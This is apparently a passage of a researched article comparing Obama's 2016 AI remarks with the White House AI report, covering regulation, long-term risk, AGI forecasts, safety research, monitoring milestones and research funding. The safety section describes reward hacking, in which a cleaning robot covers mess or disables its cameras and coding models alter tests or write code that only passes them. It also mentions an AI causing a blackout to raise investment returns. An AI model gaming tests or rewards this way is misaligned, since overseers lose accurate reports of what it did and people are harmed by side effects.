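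Pittsburgh Magazine mentioned regulation and the changing job market as themes of the conference, but did not report what any speaker said about them. The other written accounts from that week do not describe Calo's case for regulation, McDonough's questions or anything Mulligan may have said about privacy. They also do not mention autonomous weapons, discrimination by automated systems or the long-term risks of general AI. Journalists and university press offices tend to write about robots and rescued patients before liability law, so the panels may well have touched on some of these topics.

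The National theme returned in the afternoon, when the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly gave a short talk before Obama's address. He told the audience that he had started his trip to Pittsburgh by asking a $200 device in his kitchen to call him a car to the airport. He also asked them to imagine the first woman to build a controlled fire, whose neighbours may have been alarmed but were still warmed by it.

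## How did the remarks relate to the White House report on AI?

The October report and an AI event at the Frontiers Conference were both part of the White House's Future of Artificial Intelligence Initiative. The White House (2016) announced the event on 6 September. The report, which made 23 recommendations about AI, came out the day before the conference. John Holdren and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, signed its opening letter. Obama didn't mention the report in his address or on the medicine panel.

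Obama's remarks were consistent with the report on regulation and research funding. He said nothing in Pittsburgh about general AI, the safety of AI systems or how to monitor the technology's progress, three topics that take up much of the report.

### Regulation, one product at a time

The National Science and Technology Council started from products that agencies already regulated, such as cars and aircraft, and asked what should change when they contain AI. It did not propose a law on AI. It said regulators should weigh the risks that AI removes as well as those it adds. If existing rules cover a risk, regulators should check whether those rules need adapting. If new requirements would raise costs or delay useful products, regulators should look for a lighter version that protects the public equally well.

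The council used drones as its example of how this could work. In August 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration began allowing widespread non-recreational flights of drones under 55 pounds. They could fly only in daylight, at 400 feet or lower, within sight of a licensed operator and not over people. The agency planned to relax these limits as it gathered safety evidence.

Self-driving cars were harder. About one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To match that rate, a car has to handle many situations that are each very rare, and machine learning is least reliable in cases unlike its training examples. Regulators also had little data on near misses, so the council wanted the Department of Transportation to help companies share more of it.

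Obama's wish to update the FDA's rules without abolishing the agency fits this approach, but his emphasis was different. The council repeatedly warned regulators not to hold back innovation, while Obama reminded an audience that already thought government was too slow why it regulates.

The approach works best when each product has a regulator. A general-purpose language model can draft a contract, answer a medical question and write software, and no single agency in the council's scheme would be responsible for it. A medical regulator could set rules for a hospital's diagnostic program but would have little authority over the underlying model. *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'* (Cath, Wachter and colleagues, 2017) mentioned one possible remedy, a new federal body to advise on robotics and related AI. By September 2026 Obama was calling for federal AI safety laws.

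### Are the right policies the same either way?

Holdren and Smith wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to broadly match or exceed human intelligence within 20 years. The council also concluded that fears of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) should have "little impact on current policy".

The White House argued in its report that the government did not have to decide whether fears about AI's long-term risks were justified, because its near-term policies should be almost the same either way. If the fears are justified, the government should fix the security, privacy and safety problems that AI systems already have, because this builds the skills to handle worse ones. It should also fund research on the long-term risks. If the fears are unfounded, today's problems still need fixing and the research is a modest expense.

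The report's treatment of the risk from highly capable AI pleased people who disagreed about that risk. In *Review of “Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence”* (2017), Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, wrote that the council had "wisely" set the subject aside. MIRI, a Californian institute concerned with the risk, called the report "very promising" because it acknowledged the risk and backed research on it. The earlier written comments were just as divided. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, told OSTP that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and high-school debating clubs. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford sent a list of safety research topics that were ready for funding.

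However, the argument covers only policies that are worth having whether or not the danger is real, and some make sense only if it is. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a proposal for an international deal in which the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", so that advances that might otherwise take a year would take perhaps a decade. If the fears are right, the world could use that decade to make the technology safe, but if they are wrong, it would wait years for useful technology and gain little. A government can't decide whether to join such a deal without judging how likely the danger is.

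The council limited its claim to the "near-to-medium term", so its argument depended on its forecast more than it appears to. A government with decades to prepare can start with cheap policies and wait for clearer evidence before adopting expensive ones, but a government with only a few years may have to decide before that evidence arrives.

AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes another case for dealing with present problems first. It argues that the focus on general AI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the effects AI already has. This is a good reason not to neglect those effects, but it does not show that preparing for general AI can wait.

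### The 20-year forecast, ten years on

Even in 2016, the evidence was less clear than "very unlikely" implies. The council cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds of human-level general AI by 2040, only four years after the council's 20-year period ends. Someone who gives even odds by 2040 would probably not call it very unlikely by 2036.

The council distrusted such predictions because earlier ones had been too optimistic. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected a computer to beat people at chess within ten years, but it took 40. A review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 found that most expected general AI "in the next 20 years". But the council also cited a finding that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss, which is a reason to doubt confident predictions of either kind, including the council's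 own.

Many experts still expect general AI to arrive more than 20 years after 2016. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that it would arrive before 2100. If it did, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a one-in-five chance by 2039, though combining medians is imprecise. The institute also used a stricter definition than the council had, requiring an affordable system that could outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, not just match an ordinary person.

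The same survey shows how quickly forecasts can go out of date. Respondents forecast results on a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The test measures the length of software task a model can complete 80 percent of the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

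Individual forecasters have also revised their AGI timelines in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) describes how three researchers at AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their dates later during 2025. Two of them moved their dates earlier again in 2026.

The council's forecast now looks overconfident, though it could still prove right because the deadline is ten years away. Its reasoning has held up less well. The council saw a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI, and thought that attempts to reach general AI by expanding narrow systems had made little progress. Language models were trained on what looks like a narrow task, predicting the next piece of text, and they now do a very wide range of work.

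### Safety and the cleaning robot

The council said that people building an AI system should not deploy it unless they can be justifiably confident that it is safe and controllable. But it did not recommend that anyone enforce this standard. It asked professional societies to develop AI safety engineering, universities to teach ethics, and federal agencies to check the systems they used for important decisions about individuals. A company selling AI to the public could mostly judge for itself whether its product met the standard, whereas a drug company has to satisfy the FDA before it can sell a new drug.

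To explain what could go wrong, the council borrowed an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and five co-authors. They imagined a robot that cleans houses and listed five kinds of failure:

- It knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way (a negative side effect).
- It finds a way to earn its reward without cleaning (reward hacking).
- It throws out a stray phone as readily as a sweet wrapper, because nobody has time to check every decision (a failure of scalable oversight).
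- It tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration).
- It cleans an office using habits learned on a factory floor, where they were harmless (a failure to cope with distributional shift).

Reward hacking happens because engineers have to reward something they can measure. They cannot directly reward a cleaning robot for "a clean house", so they might reward it for seeing no mess. The robot can then earn the reward by cleaning, but also by switching off its cameras or covering the mess with something it can't see through. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward, and a more capable robot may find more of these shortcuts.

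AI models that write software have since done much the same. When developers reward a model for code that passes a set of tests, it sometimes learns to alter the tests or to write code that works only on them. Obama's 2026 example of an AI causing a blackout to raise the return on an investment is closer to the vase example, because the system achieves its goal but does terrible damage in the process.

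The council saw unfairness as a similar technical problem, because developers can cause it without meaning to. In an example it took from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, a program that looks for false names might learn to suspect any first name that appears only once in its data. This could work well for most people, but it would more often flag people from a small ethnic group with its own names, because the group is small.

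Obama was more optimistic than his advisers about the use of data in criminal justice. He told the audience that their work with data could make the criminal justice system "smarter and fairer". The council hoped so too, but it also cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica that had found evidence of racial bias in a risk score some judges used.

### Watching for general AI

Recommendations 10 to 12 were about keeping track of the technology. The council wanted its AI subcommittee to report regularly to senior officials, the government to follow progress in other countries, and companies to tell the government when important milestones might be near. Obama had made a similar suggestion in the WIRED interview. MIRI quotes him as seeing "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general AI on the horizon, so that later generations could work out what to do.

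Researchers at the workshops had suggested three kinds of milestone. Two of them have largely been reached.

| Sign of progress | The council's example | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One system does broader, less structured tasks | A robot that does all routine housecleaning as well as a person | Software has become much more general, but household robots lag well behind |
| One method replaces several | A single method works in areas that used to need different ones | Largely reached: similar neural networks handle text, images and sound |
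| Learning carries over to new tasks | A system trained to translate English into Spanish quickly learns to translate Chinese into French or write Russian poetry | Reached: a single language model can do all of these |

The council did not say what the government should do once a milestone was reached, so officials could have followed all of these developments closely and still had no plan.

It also suggested surveying experts repeatedly to see how their views changed. The Forecasting Research Institute now does this every month, with a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters.

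In 2016 most basic AI research came from universities and from companies that regularly published their results. The council warned that competition could make companies more secretive, which would make progress harder to follow and might worry the public. This has partly come true. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training details, citing competition as one reason. The council had relied on companies to volunteer information, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in August 2024 when they agreed to let the federal AI Safety Institute test major new models before release.

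### Paying for research

The address and the report were closest on research funding. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the council wanted that spending to rise steadily, especially for basic research. A company pays the full cost of such research but receives only part of the benefit, because others can use the results. The council cited studies suggesting that this kept total spending on research and development at a quarter to a half of what would be best for economic growth.

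Obama defended public research in terms similar to the report's but did not ask for more money for AI. He gave the example of Siri, which the report traces to a project funded by DARPA.

Obama and the council also agreed that the field had too few women. Obama said he did not want a brilliant idea to go unheard because the person who had it was a woman. The council reported that women made up 18 percent of computer science graduates, down from 37 percent in 1984, and 13.7 percent of participants at a leading AI conference in 2015.

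The government also spread its research money very unevenly. DARPA had paid for an AI tutor that trained Navy recruits to run computer systems, and the recruits frequently outperformed Navy experts with seven to ten years' experience. A similar tutor might help the displaced drivers Obama was concerned about. But the Department of Labor had a research budget of $14 million, compared with more than $30 billion at the National Institutes of Health.

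The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, released with the report, set research goals, such as making systems better able to explain their decisions, and described how agencies should coordinate their work. Cath and colleagues considered it a detailed outline of interesting research goals rather than a plan for society.

Companies have since led in building the most capable models, as the council expected. The AI Now Institute says the government has more recently acted as "chief enabler", using investment, executive power and a lack of regulation to help American companies get ahead.

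### What critics thought was missing

Cath and colleagues, who compared the report with others from Britain and the European Parliament, made the broadest objection. They thought the council had offered tactics without a strategy because it had not said what kind of society AI should help to build. Companies would then end up deciding, though voters cannot hold them to account. Cath and colleagues conceded that the report may never have been meant to set out such a vision. That is a reasonable defence of the council, but it does not address their worry about leaving the decision to companies.

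Cath and colleagues were also dissatisfied with the council's treatment of autonomous weapons. The council recommended a single government policy consistent with international humanitarian law, which requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid excessive civilian harm. Since 2012 the Pentagon had required senior officials to review any weapon that could select and attack targets by itself, before development and again before use. Cath and colleagues thought AI would change conflict too much for existing principles to be enough.

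Bundy liked the report but found several gaps. A doctor responsible for a diagnosis cannot accept a machine's answer without an explanation, and the council had not said how to provide one. It did list partial remedies, such as testing a system with invented cases and publishing details of its design. These can reveal that a system is unreliable or biased, but they may not explain why it reached a particular diagnosis.

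Bundy also thought the council had said too little about companies' collection of personal data, though he noted that an earlier White House report had covered privacy. He feared that AI would destroy jobs faster than society could adjust, causing a period of mass unemployment even if new work eventually appeared. The December report, published a month after he wrote this, said it was uncertain how strong the effects would be and how quickly they would arrive, and advised policymakers to prepare for a range of outcomes.

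### Which recommendations were carried out?

Recommendation 15 of the White House report called for a second report, on automation and jobs, by the end of 2016. The Executive Office of the President released it that December.

Few of the other recommendations are as easy to check as Recommendation 15, which named an author, a product and a deadline. Many were requests for agencies to "explore", "consider" or "continue" something, which an agency could do without producing anything public. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) observed that the White House had left most of the bigger questions to future legislators. The administration had little time to act on the recommendations because it left office 100 days after publishing them.
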